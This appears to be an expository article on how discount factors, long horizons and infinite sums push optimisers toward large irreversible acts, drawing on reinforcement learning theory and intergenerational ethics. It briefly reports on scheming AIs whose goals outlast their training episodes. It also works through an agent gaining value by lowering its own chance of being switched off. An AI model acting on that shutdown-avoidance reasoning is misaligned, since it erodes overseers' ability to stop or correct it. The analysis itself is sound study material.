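# How long horizons and summing over time push optimisers toward extreme policies

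## Adding up outcomes over time

An optimiser is a system that compares options and picks the one with the highest score on some objective. A chess program is an optimiser, and economists also model households planning their savings and governments choosing among public works as optimisers. Many such choices involve weighing a loss today against benefits that arrive over years or centuries. The objective then needs a rule for combining outcomes at different dates into a single number, and the choice of rule strongly affects behaviour. An optimiser that gives enough weight to the distant future will accept almost any one-time loss for a small gain that lasts. This problem arises in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards), in the economics of long-lived investments, and in the ethics of future generations.

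### Three ways to score a stream of rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, define it as a mapping from every state to a probability distribution over the actions available there. An agent that follows a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. To rank policies, we have to score their streams.

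The simplest score is the finite sum, which adds up the rewards through a last step T and weights every step equally. Without a last step, a stream with a reward of 1 per step and a stream with a reward of 2 per step both add up to infinity, so we cannot use the sum to rank them.

A long-run average avoids this problem by dividing the sum by the number of steps and letting that number grow without limit. The two streams then score 1 and 2. However, outcomes in any finite stretch of time don't affect this average. Even a loss of a million in the first step leaves it unchanged, because the loss is spread over endless steps.

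The usual choice in reinforcement learning is the discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90%. If γ is 0 the agent is myopic and only the immediate reward matters. As long as rewards stay within some bound and γ is below 1, the sum is finite even though the stream never ends.

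The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that carry most of the weight. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. For γ near 1, about 63% of the weight falls within the effective horizon and 37% beyond it. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the point by which half the weight has accumulated. At γ = 0.95, the quasi-horizon is 20 steps and Hutter's effective horizon is about 14. Hutter says such an agent plans no farther than 10 to 20 steps ahead.

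### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent can pay a one-time cost C now and in return receive an extra reward b in every later step, for ever. Everything else about the stream stays the same. The act changes the discounted sum by

−C + bγ + bγ² + bγ³ + …

Call the sum of the weights S = γ + γ² + γ³ + …. Multiplying S by γ removes its first term, so γS = S − γ, which gives S = γ/(1−γ). The act raises the total exactly when

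C < bγ/(1−γ).

The right-hand side is the break-even loss, the largest one-time loss worth accepting for a given lasting gain. For b = 1, its values are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps that carry half the weight | Break-even cost for b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 14 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 999 |

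The break-even loss is one less than the effective horizon because the agent takes the loss in the present step and the gain starts in the next. Without discounting, a gain of b per step over T later steps adds up to bT, so with b = 1 the break-even loss is T. With both a discount factor and a last step, it is bγ(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), which is about 63 for b = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 100.

Suppose a plant earns 100 a day and a refit would add 1 a day, or one per cent, from tomorrow on. At γ = 0.9 the refit is worth less than a tenth of one day's earnings, but at γ = 0.999 it is worth almost ten full days of them. This sensitivity near 1 is easy to miss because 0.99 and 0.999 look nearly the same, yet 0.999 permits a cost about ten times as large. Under a long-run average, any finite cost C is acceptable for any positive b, so there is no break-even cost.

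### What makes an act extreme

An "extreme" policy here is one that is large, irreversible and all-or-nothing. The table shows why such policies are large. They are irreversible because a permanent gain usually requires a permanent change. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier state. Hutter objects that the real world is different, since someone who loses an arm does not get it back.

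The choice is all-or-nothing because net value is linear in the scale of the act. Suppose the agent can act at any scale x between 0 and 1, giving up xC in reward now for a gain of xb at every later step. The net value is x times (bγ/(1−γ) − C), so the best scale is 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative. A small increase in γ past the threshold therefore moves the agent from not acting to acting at full scale. With diminishing returns, where each further unit of reward given up yields a smaller lasting gain, the best scale rises gradually with γ.

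An extreme act can still be right. A surgeon is right to amputate a gangrenous arm, even though the act is large, irreversible and all-or-nothing. Arrow (1995) points out in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* that nuclear waste rules requiring the chance of rupture to be very small over ten thousand years imply almost no discounting, and few people think such caution absurd.

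The danger comes from errors in b and omissions from C. The factor γ/(1−γ) multiplies any error in b, so at γ = 0.999, an optimiser that overestimates the gain by 0.1 per step will accept losses up to 100 larger than the true gain justifies. C includes only the losses that the objective measures, so the optimiser ignores any harm that the reward leaves out.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

"Horizon" has three easily confused meanings. In the break-even rule, it means how much of the future counts toward the score, which is T for a finite sum and 1/(1−γ) for a discounted one.

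How far ahead an agent plans is a separate matter. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) define the planning horizon as the number of steps an agent plans before it starts to execute them. They compared language-model agents that chose one tool call at a time with agents that wrote out a whole plan and revised it only when a call failed. Both kinds of agent had the same objective, a correct answer, and differed only in how they planned. On question-answering tasks they did about equally well, and the full planners used between a third and half as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

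An agent with a short planning horizon can also fail at a long-term objective. In an example adapted from Hutter, an agent can collect a prize only once, and the prize is worth (k−1)/k at step k, so its value is 0 at the first step, then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks two steps ahead and replans at every step always finds that the prize will be worth more if it waits one more step, so it never collects it.

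The third use of "horizon" describes a model's ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by the AI evaluation group METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR stresses that this measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works alone. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes this measure from a task's own horizon, which is the number of sequential decisions the task requires.

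A system may score high on one of these and low on another. For example, a model that can finish a task of many hours may have an objective that counts only outcomes up to the end of the task. An objective that counts outcomes centuries ahead has little effect if the system is too weak to find or carry out the highest-scoring action.

Many AI systems learn in episodes. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, and rewards after it ends don't count toward the agent's objective. Chen and colleagues define it as one complete attempt at a task, from a set start to success, failure or time-out. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that the word covers two things. The "intuitive episode" is whatever natural unit the designer has chosen, such as a game of chess. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training directly pressures the system to care about results. If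 training runs from January to July, that span cannot exceed six months, though it may be much shorter.

Designers cannot assume that the period they label an episode is the period over which training encourages an agent to gather reward. Carlsmith describes a test by Krueger and colleagues in which each day counted as one episode, and the agent could either take 1 unit of reward that day or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient methods, which shift a policy towards the actions that earned more, learned to take the 1 unit. Some runs of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, settled on passing the reward along about 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward from later episodes.

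Even if we measure the incentivized episode correctly, its length limits only what training directly rewards, and the trained system's own goal may extend further ahead. Carlsmith suggests that a system trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, because both goals may earn the same reward in training.

### Why discount at all

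A discount factor can stand for several quite different things, and the formula looks the same whichever it is.

One reason to discount future outcomes is pure time preference, which gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. Its yearly rate is written ρ. Another reason is growing wealth. If people in fifty years are richer, an extra hundred euros will benefit them less than it would benefit someone now. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, measures how fast that benefit falls as people get richer. The Ramsey equation, covered in a later section, adds the two effects together.

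Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and philosophers to this difference. Economists mostly discount commodities, the goods that people buy and sell, but philosophers take them to be discounting people's wellbeing. Broome thinks one can consistently discount commodities without discounting wellbeing. The right γ in the break-even rule therefore depends on the units of b. Economic growth is a reason to discount a lasting gain in income, but not one already measured in wellbeing.

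A yearly interest rate r corresponds to γ = 1/(1+r). Then γ/(1−γ) equals 1/r, so the break-even cost of a permanent yearly gain b is b/r. This is a hundred times the yearly gain at a rate of 1%, and ten times at 10%. For a single benefit fifty years away, Arrow gives a present value of 61% of its full value at a rate of 1%, 14% at 4%, and less than 1% at 10%. The 10% rate was official United States policy for twenty years.

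In reinforcement learning the motive is often convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor "artificial" when nothing in the problem corresponds to it and it belongs only to the method of solution. The attractions are real. The sums stay finite. The standard calculation also becomes a contraction, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains: each pass brings any two estimates of value closer together by at least the factor γ, so repeated passes settle on one answer. A lower γ makes estimates less noisy as well, at the cost of bias. But an engineer who sets γ = 0.99 so that training runs smoothly has also set the price the system will pay for a permanent gain, perhaps without meaning to. (In finite problems the best policy stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, a fact known as Blackwell optimality, which belongs to the next section.)

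The remaining reason is that the future may not arrive. Suppose an agent does not discount at all, but at each step there is a constant chance 1−γ that everything stops: someone switches the machine off, or the firm fails. To reach step 1 the agent must survive once, which has probability γ. To reach step 2 it must survive twice, with probability γ². *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result: the chance of reaching step t is γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore

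r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

which is the discounted sum again, term by term. An agent with no time preference and a 1% chance of ending at each step ranks policies exactly as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99 does.

If the chance of ending at each step is a constant 1−γ, the expected number of later steps is γ/(1−γ), the same factor that appears in the break-even rule. So the agent should accept a loss of up to b times the number of later steps it expects, just as it should accept a loss of up to bT when it knows that T steps remain. For humanity, with a constant extinction risk of h per century, the discount factor per century is 1−h and the expected number of later centuries is (1−h)/h.

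When there are separate reasons for discounting, their discount factors multiply. A time preference of 0.99 per step and a 0.99 chance of surviving each step give a joint factor of about 0.98, which lowers the break-even cost for b = 1 from 99 to about 49.

The equivalence holds only while the chance of ending is constant and the agent cannot change it. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a fixed γ may misrepresent cases where termination depends on the state or the agent's actions. An agent may well be able to make the future count for more by lowering the chance of ending, which it cannot do by acting on its time preference. If it can permanently cut that chance from 1% to 0.5% per step, the expected number of later steps rises from 99 to 199. For an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step, it would be worth giving up as much as 100 in reward once to achieve that reduction.

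## Discounted, total and average reward: when the drastic act becomes optimal

Consider an agent that earns 1 per step. It may once, at any step, take a loss of 1,000 instead of that step's reward, and it then earns 1.1 on every step after that, forever. The process has two states, before and after the act, and the agent cannot return to the first. Whether it should act depends on how it adds up its rewards.

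### A threshold of 10,011 steps

An agent that acts gives up 1,001, which is the loss of 1,000 plus the 1 it would otherwise have earned. In return it gets an extra 0.1 at every later step. With C = 1,001 and b = 0.1, the break-even rule from the previous section becomes

1,001 < 0.1γ/(1−γ), or γ > 1,001/1,001.1 ≈ 0.9999001.

This threshold γ corresponds to an effective horizon of 10,011 steps. Even at γ = 0.999, acting yields a discounted total of only about 99, against 1,000 for never acting. At γ = 0.99999, acting yields about 109,000, against 100,000. An agent with γ above the threshold should act immediately, because each step of delay multiplies the net benefit by γ.

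A finite sum gives the same threshold. Over T steps, an agent that never acts collects T, and an agent that acts at the first step collects −1,000 + 1.1(T−1), or 1.1T − 1,001.1. The two totals are equal at T = 10,011, and acting gives the higher total for any larger T. If the objective has both a last step and a discount factor, the effective horizon must be longer for acting to be better. In an episode of 20,000 steps, it must exceed about 12,570 steps.

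Such disagreements between criteria are common. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment with three actions, where a different one is best under each criterion. The first action has the highest total reward over five steps, 6 against 0 for the others. The second has the highest discounted total at γ = 0.9, with 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. The third has the highest long-run average, 11 per step.

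### Infinite totals and long-run averages

Without a discount factor or a last step, both totals in our example are infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher rule out any comparison between infinite policy values, which leaves the two policies tied. They would still be tied if the loss were a trillion, or if the act permanently lowered the reward from 1 to 0.9, so an infinite total gives an agent no reason to avoid lasting harm either.

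Dividing total reward by the number of steps, T, breaks the tie. Never acting averages 1 per step, while acting averages 1.1 − 1,001.1/T, which approaches 1.1 as T grows. A finite loss doesn't affect the long-run average, so the act is optimal under this criterion however large that loss is.

This holds only if the loss happens once. Suppose the improvement wears off after K steps and the agent has to take the loss again. The average is then 1.1 − 1,001.1/K, which exceeds 1 only if K is greater than 10,011. So the average-reward criterion counts recurring losses in full but ignores anything that happens in states the agent leaves for good.

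An agent that maximises only average reward also has no reason to limit one-off losses or to act soon. If a second button gave the same 1.1 per step for a one-off loss of 10, the agent would rank the two buttons equally. It would also be indifferent between acting now and acting after a million steps.

Now let the agent act with some small probability p at each step. For any p above 0 it will eventually act, so its long-run average is 1.1. At p = 0 the average is 1. A change in p from zero to one in a billion thus moves the score by the full 0.1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, warn that jumps of this kind can make gradient-based learning inefficient. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards used here.)

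Montúfar and Rauh (2017), in *Geometry of Policy Improvement*, identify a condition that rules out the jumps. If, under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through states with a fixed period, the discounted sum multiplied by 1−γ approaches the average reward at a uniform rate across policies as γ approaches 1. An irreversible act violates this condition. For each fixed p, the discounted score still approaches 1.1, but the smaller p is, the closer γ must be to 1 before the score gets near 1.1.

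### Refinements that use the loss to break ties

To see where the loss went, we can split the discounted value of a policy into parts. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, uses an expansion due to Miller and Veinott:

discounted value = (average reward)/(1−γ) + bias + error term,

where the error term goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. The bias is the sum of all the differences between the reward at each step and the long-run average. For our agent the parts are easy to read off:

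- never acting: 1/(1−γ) + 0
- acting at once: 1.1/(1−γ) − 1,001.1

The loss is part of the bias, which stays the same size as γ rises. The factor 1/(1−γ), which multiplies the improvement of 0.1, grows without limit. The two lines cross at 1/(1−γ) = 10,011, as before.

A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the policies with the highest average reward. This criterion restores the preference for smaller losses: the button that loses 10 has a bias of −11.1 and beats the one that loses 1,000. It also restores the preference for acting early, since each step of delay lowers the bias by 0.1. But acting still beats never acting, whose average of 1 rules it out before biases are compared. The size of the loss can affect the choice only between policies with equal averages. If a loss of 1,000 led to a single reward of 900 at the next step and no further gain, for example, acting and never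 acting would both average 1, and a bias-optimal agent would not act.

The timing of rewards can also matter. Schneckenreither compares two loops, one with rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, the other with 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1, but their biases are 0.5 and −0.5 respectively, so bias optimality selects the loop that gives the reward sooner.

Some ties survive even this. Dewanto and Gallagher show two routes that each collect a total of 2 before rewards stop. Average and bias are the same for both, although one route is better at any positive discount factor below 1. In 1969 Veinott introduced a ladder of criteria for such cases. A policy is n-discount optimal if, for every rival policy and every starting state,

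(its discounted value − the rival's discounted value)/(1−γ)ⁿ

has a limit of at least 0 as γ goes to 1. At n = −1 this is average optimality and at n = 0 it is bias optimality. Higher values of n magnify differences that vanish near γ = 1, such as the difference between the two routes. In our example the numerator is 0.1/(1−γ) − 1,001.1, which tends to infinity, so acting wins at every n.

Blackwell optimality is the strictest criterion in this hierarchy. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and it is n-discount optimal for every n. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) recount in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* that, with k states, any (k−2)-discount optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. Our process has two states, so bias optimality, the n = 0 criterion, is enough.

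Overtaking avoids discount factors altogether and compares running totals. One policy overtakes another if its running total is ahead from some step on. Acting falls 1,001 behind at the first step and moves ahead after step 10,011. With a loss of a trillion it moves ahead after about ten trillion steps, and the verdict is the same. (Overtaking also has a history as an ethical criterion, which the next section covers.)

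| Criterion | When acting beats never acting | What a one-time loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over T steps | T above 10,011 | counts in full |
| Discounted sum | effective horizon above 10,011 | counts in full |
| Undiscounted infinite total | never; the two tie | nothing |
| Average reward | always | nothing |
| Bias, higher n-discount, Blackwell | always | breaks ties between equal averages |
| Overtaking | always | breaks ties between equal averages |

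### How close to 1 is close enough

Blackwell's result that such a policy exists depends on the problem being finite. With finitely many states and actions, the discounted value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two policies either are identical or cross finitely many times. There are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so there is a last crossing below 1, and the ranking is fixed beyond it.

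This argument can fail when there are infinitely many options. Suppose option j carries a one-time penalty of 10ʲ and permanently raises the reward to 2 − 1/j. For any given γ some finite j is best, but the best j keeps rising as γ approaches 1, so a more patient agent accepts a larger penalty. No option is Blackwell optimal, and none has the highest average reward.

The ranking of two policies may flip several times before the last crossing. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives 6 at the next step, followed by a loss of 8. Agents with γ between 1/4 and 1/2 prefer the second action, while agents with a lower or higher γ prefer the first. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can change any number of times as γ increases, so a test at one discount factor may be a poor guide to behaviour at a higher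 one.

They define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This is stricter than requiring one particular policy to stay optimal above that value. In their example, a third action ties with taking the payment of 1 at exactly γ = 3/4, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4, although taking the payment is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards.

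They also give a ceiling for it that a designer can calculate without solving the problem. Write all rewards and probabilities as fractions with a common denominator m, let r be the largest reward numerator in absolute value, and let k be the number of states. With N = 2k−1 and L = 2k·r·m²ᵏ·4ᵏ, an effective horizon of

2·N^(N/2+2)·(L+1)^N

steps is always enough. If we multiply the rewards in our example by ten to make them whole numbers, which doesn't alter any ranking, this comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ steps, when 10,011 is the true figure. A γ that close to 1 isn't even usable on ordinary hardware, because standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Dewanto and Gallagher make a related point about precision: in practice γ must be above the threshold but not too near 1, or the computation may recover only average or bias optimality.

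The ceiling has since come down a long way. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, compare policies that differ in only one state, which leads to much smaller polynomials. For whole-number rewards of at most W in absolute value and probabilities with common denominator M, they show that an effective horizon above

1 + 4W·Mᵏ⁻¹·B

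suffices, where B is the largest binomial coefficient of order k+1. In our example W = 10,000, M = 1 and B = 3, so the ceiling is 120,001 steps, about twelve times the true value.

Some problems do have enormous thresholds. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent may either wait or give up some reward to attempt to secure a permanent reward of 1 per step. An attempt succeeds only if several moves in a row succeed, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. A Blackwell-optimal agent keeps trying. If each attempt loses 1 unit of reward and requires six moves that each have a one-in-ten chance of success, the threshold is an effective horizon of about a million steps. This follows from the break-even rule, since the agent should expect to need about a million attempts.

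In tasks that are certain to end, using a discount factor above the threshold does not sacrifice total reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats each reasoning problem as a process with a last step, and proves that a Blackwell-optimal policy then also maximises the undiscounted total. For any finite collection of problems, the largest of their thresholds works for all of them, but a γ chosen this way is not guaranteed to work for problems outside the collection.

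### The same γ in seconds and in days

A discount factor applies per step, but the formula doesn't specify how long a step lasts. So in our example, the effective horizon at which the act becomes worthwhile could be an afternoon or a generation.

| Length of one step | Length of 10,011 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1 minute | about 7 days |
| 1 hour | about 417 days |
| 1 day | about 27 years |

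In continuous time, *Stabilization Learning* (2026) discounts a cost that lies a time t ahead by e^(−βt), where β is a rate per unit of time, so γ = e^(−β) for a step of one unit. A step of Δ units has the discount factor e^(−βΔ), so halving the length of a step replaces its discount factor with the square root.

Suppose an agent runs a plant with one decision per day and γ = 0.9999, and a refit would add 0.1 to the daily reward. The agent will accept a one-time loss of up to about 1,000 to get the refit. Engineers then speed the controller up to one decision per second and leave γ unchanged. The refit now adds about a millionth per step, and the largest acceptable loss falls to about 0.012. To keep the original preferences, they would have to raise γ to about 0.9999999988.

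Lengthening an agent's time steps is more worrying than shortening them. If an agent moves from choosing single keystrokes to choosing whole days of work and γ stays the same, its horizon in calendar time grows by the same factor as its steps. It will then accept far larger losses for the same improvement per day.

### Is γ part of the goal?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue against the usual practice of discounting in continuing tasks, where the agent runs indefinitely without resets. The standard definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can store a separate action for each state. Large problems require function approximation, where a compact model such as a neural network covers many states and can't represent every policy.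 One policy the model can represent may then be better than another in some states and worse in others, and the definition doesn't determine which is best.

A designer could rank policies by weighting the states. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on where the agent starts, because in a continuing task it may never return to those states and "they do not deserve special treatment". They prefer to weight each state by how much time the agent spends there in the long run. The weighted discounted value then equals the average reward divided by 1−γ. The ranking is therefore the same for any γ, which makes γ a setting of the algorithm rather than part of the goal.

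In our example, this repair makes acting score higher than never acting even at γ = 0, by 1.1 to 1. An agent that acts spends nearly all its time in the state after the act, so the weighting measures its value there, after the loss has occurred. Naik and colleagues are right that start states are a tiny part of a long life, but one-time losses fall in exactly such states. If the loss is harm to people, we have little reason to leave it out just because it is brief and early.

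Later work mostly refines the average-reward approach. Dewanto and Gallagher argue that average-reward methods can be extended to Veinott's more selective optimality criteria. Schneckenreither's algorithm does part of this. It learns the average reward separately, compares actions using a discount factor at or near 1, and breaks remaining ties with a lower discount factor. Either approach would stop an agent from giving up 1,000 units of reward when giving up 10 would achieve the same average, but neither limits how much the agent will give up for a higher average.

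Grand-Clément and Petrik accept that γ is a real preference in some applications and just a convenience in others. The right γ depends on which case applies. If γ reflects a real chance of shutdown, the threshold of 10,011 steps is a property of the task. If γ only approximates an average, raising it improves the approximation but also removes the limit on acceptable losses.

It matters much less for predicting what an agent will do. Naik and colleagues concede that in common algorithms such as Q-learning, which choose actions greedily by discounted value, γ "actually changes the problem being solved". Schneckenreither gives the example of a robot that can run a printer loop with an average reward of 1 per step or a mail loop with an average of 2. When γ is below about 0.80, the printer loop is optimal under discounting, whatever the designer thinks γ stands for.

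*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) renews the criticism from the perspective of robot planning, calling discounting "a kind of mathematical hack". In its example, an agent can stay put forever at a cost of 1 per step, or walk to a goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, after which costs stop. Walking costs 15 in total and staying costs infinitely much, yet with discounting, staying is optimal for any positive γ below about 0.916.

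As with the drastic act, the agent can accept a one-time loss for a permanent improvement, and a low enough γ makes it refuse. Here the refusal looks like a defect, because the losses from the walk are small and the objective includes all of them. If the loss were 1,000 and didn't count harm to others, the same refusal would protect them. Discounting works the same way in both cases, because it depends only on when rewards arrive.

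## Infinite time and unlimited sacrifice

In the ethics of future generations, setting γ to 1 expresses the moral position that a person's wellbeing counts the same whenever they live. The discount factor then no longer limits how much one generation should sacrifice for the others. The economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out the consequences in the 1960s. Arrow, who considered them a "crushing answer" to treating generations equally, later restated them as a single choice.

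### An investment open to one generation

Arrow starts with a world where output is constant and all goods perish, so nobody can save. An investment opportunity then appears, and only the first generation can take it. For each unit that this generation gives up, every later generation receives a small amount α. The argument has five premises:

1. The world lasts for ever.
2. Wellbeing has equal weight at every date.
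3. The value of a history is the sum of wellbeing over all dates.
4. The gain never fades.
5. The opportunity comes only once.

If the first generation gives up one unit of income, it loses a finite amount of wellbeing. Each later generation gains a little, and there are infinitely many of them, so the gains outweigh the loss however small α is. The same holds for the next unit and the one after that, so for any sacrifice short of the whole income, a larger one is better. Arrow doesn't conclude that the first generation should give up everything, because each further unit may become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. There is therefore no best sacrifice. Arrow calls this result unacceptable, and thinks the same of very high sacrifices that stop well short of 100%.

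There is no best sacrifice because time is infinite. Suppose the first generation has an income of 100, α is 0.001, and wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, so every halving of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount. If the world ends after a known number of later generations, the first generation does have a best sacrifice.

| Later generations | Best sacrifice out of 100 |
|---|---|
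| 1,000 or fewer | 0 |
| 2,000 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | about 90 |
| 100,000 | about 99 |
| 1,000,000 | about 99.9 |

A finite world avoids the paradox, but if it lasts long enough the first generation should still give up nearly everything.

Discounting later generations has the same effect as reducing their number. Their total weight, γ/(1−γ), replaces their number in the table. At γ = 0.99 per generation, this weight is only 99, so the first generation should give up nothing. Arrow rejects the premise of equal weight for this reason and tentatively suggests a pure time preference of about 1% a year.

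Arrow is still drawn to treating generations equally, and tries to explain time preference by an agent-relative morality in which a generation may give extra weight to its own wellbeing but should treat all later generations alike. This alone doesn't limit the sacrifice. Even if each later generation counts for only a thousandth as much as the first, infinitely many thousandths outweigh any finite loss. Arrow gets a limit by adding that no generation controls its successors, since each can consume what it inherits. In the resulting game between generations, each saves roughly as much as it would under a constant discount rate. But this reasoning assumes that investments are short-lived or reversible. Arrow sets irreversible investments aside, so the argument doesn't cover an irreversible act that secures the gain for everyone who comes later.

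Dropping the sum is another option. A planner who ranks histories by their worst-off generation would refuse Arrow's investment, because it makes the first generation worse off than all the others. But this planner also sees no value in helping anyone who isn't worst off. Koopmans's original argument doesn't assume a sum. He proved that any ranking of endless streams must favour earlier dates in some cases if it is continuous (tiny changes never cause jumps) and sensitive (a stream that is better at some date and worse at none ranks higher).

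If the gain fades fast enough, the total is finite even when all generations are weighted equally. A gain that starts at b and shrinks by 1% per generation adds up to 100b, so no sacrifice larger than 100b is worth making. Gains of b, b/2, b/3, b/4 and so on fade too slowly. Their total passes 10b after 12,367 generations and 20b after about 272 million, and it keeps growing without limit.

The last premise looks the most artificial, since an investment that is feasible today should also be feasible tomorrow. Arrow replies that a sound ranking must handle any physically possible set of options, even an unrealistic one. He then sets this defence aside and lets every generation invest, and the best plan still has each generation save about two-thirds of its income or more.

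### Waiting for ever

When every generation can invest, each can also reinvest the proceeds and leave the enjoyment to a later generation. The philosopher John Pollock gave an example of this problem in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. On any day, it would be better to wait one more day before drinking it, but never drinking it is the worst plan.

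Hutter's one-time prize, worth (k−1)/k at step k, has the same structure. Without discounting, even an agent with perfect foresight has no best step to collect it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best. At γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 tie, and the optimal wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Discounting solves the problem only if the prize grows slowly enough. If it grows by 2% per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 will also wait forever, since each step of delay multiplies the discounted prize by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. Bounding utility doesn't solve the problem either. *The Doubling Box* describes a box whose contents double every day until someone opens it, and then a variant in which the value of the contents only approaches the owner's maximum utility. In both cases, opening the box a day later is always better. *Satan, Saint Peter and saint Petersburg*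 calls this pattern a "discontinuity at infinity", where a sequence of ever better choices converges to a choice that is much worse.

In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth* (1965), Koopmans found the pattern in a standard growth model. Society can build up capital and later run it down in a burst of consumption. Shiell explains in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (2005) that if the population grows at a constant rate and every person counts equally, a later burst benefits more people, so postponing it is always better and it never comes. In the limit, society saves everything and nobody benefits from the savings.

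Counting every person equally in a population that grows by 1% a year amounts to discounting average wellbeing at −1%. Koopmans showed that zero is the lowest rate at which an optimal path exists. A planner in this model can therefore give equal weight to every generation, but not to every person in an endlessly growing population. Koopmans took this to suggest that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

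Shiell's remedy is to rule out any path on which consumption ever falls. This excludes bursts of consumption, since consumption has to fall after them, so society no longer has a reason to save for one. But the remedy wouldn't protect the first generation in Arrow's example. That generation consumes little and everyone after it is better off, so consumption never falls.

An agent can also postpone a reward forever by accepting one sacrifice after another. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven in return for one day in Hell. At the end of that day, before the man has gone to Heaven, God offers him two more days there for another day in Hell, and so on. Each deal is worth taking, but a man who takes them all spends eternity in Hell. If he stops after n deals, he gets 2n days in Heaven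 for n days in Hell, so taking one more deal before stopping is always better and no number of deals is best.

In a companion puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but will lose her place in the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any particular piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that if she can bind herself, she should commit to some large finite number, although no number is best. If she can't, and her present choice has no influence on later ones, she may lose the Garden without ever choosing irrationally. The commitment must also be extremely firm, because if she has even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she will take infinitely many with probability 1.

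### Equal treatment without a score

Three requirements for an ethical ranking of endless streams seem modest. Swapping the wellbeing of two generations should make no difference (equal treatment). A stream that is better for someone and worse for nobody should rank higher (the Pareto principle). The ranking should also be continuous. Two streams are enough to show the conflict:

- A: 1, 0, 0, 0, …
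- B: 0, 0, 0, 0, …

The Pareto principle ranks A above B. Equal treatment lets us move the 1 in A to the thousandth place, or the millionth, without changing A's rank. But the later the 1 comes, the longer the stream matches B. Under the simplest form of continuity, A therefore can't rank above B, which contradicts the Pareto principle. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that the conflict remains even if two streams count as close only when they are close at every date.

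Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity*, proved that even without continuity, no rule can assign a real number to every endless stream and satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto principle. They build a pair of streams for each real number between 0 and 1. Within each pair, one stream is better for a single generation, so there is a gap between the two scores. The two requirements imply that gaps from different pairs never overlap, so each gap must contain a fraction that no other gap contains. There aren't enough fractions for every gap, because one can list all fractions in a sequence but can't do this for the real numbers between 0 and 1.

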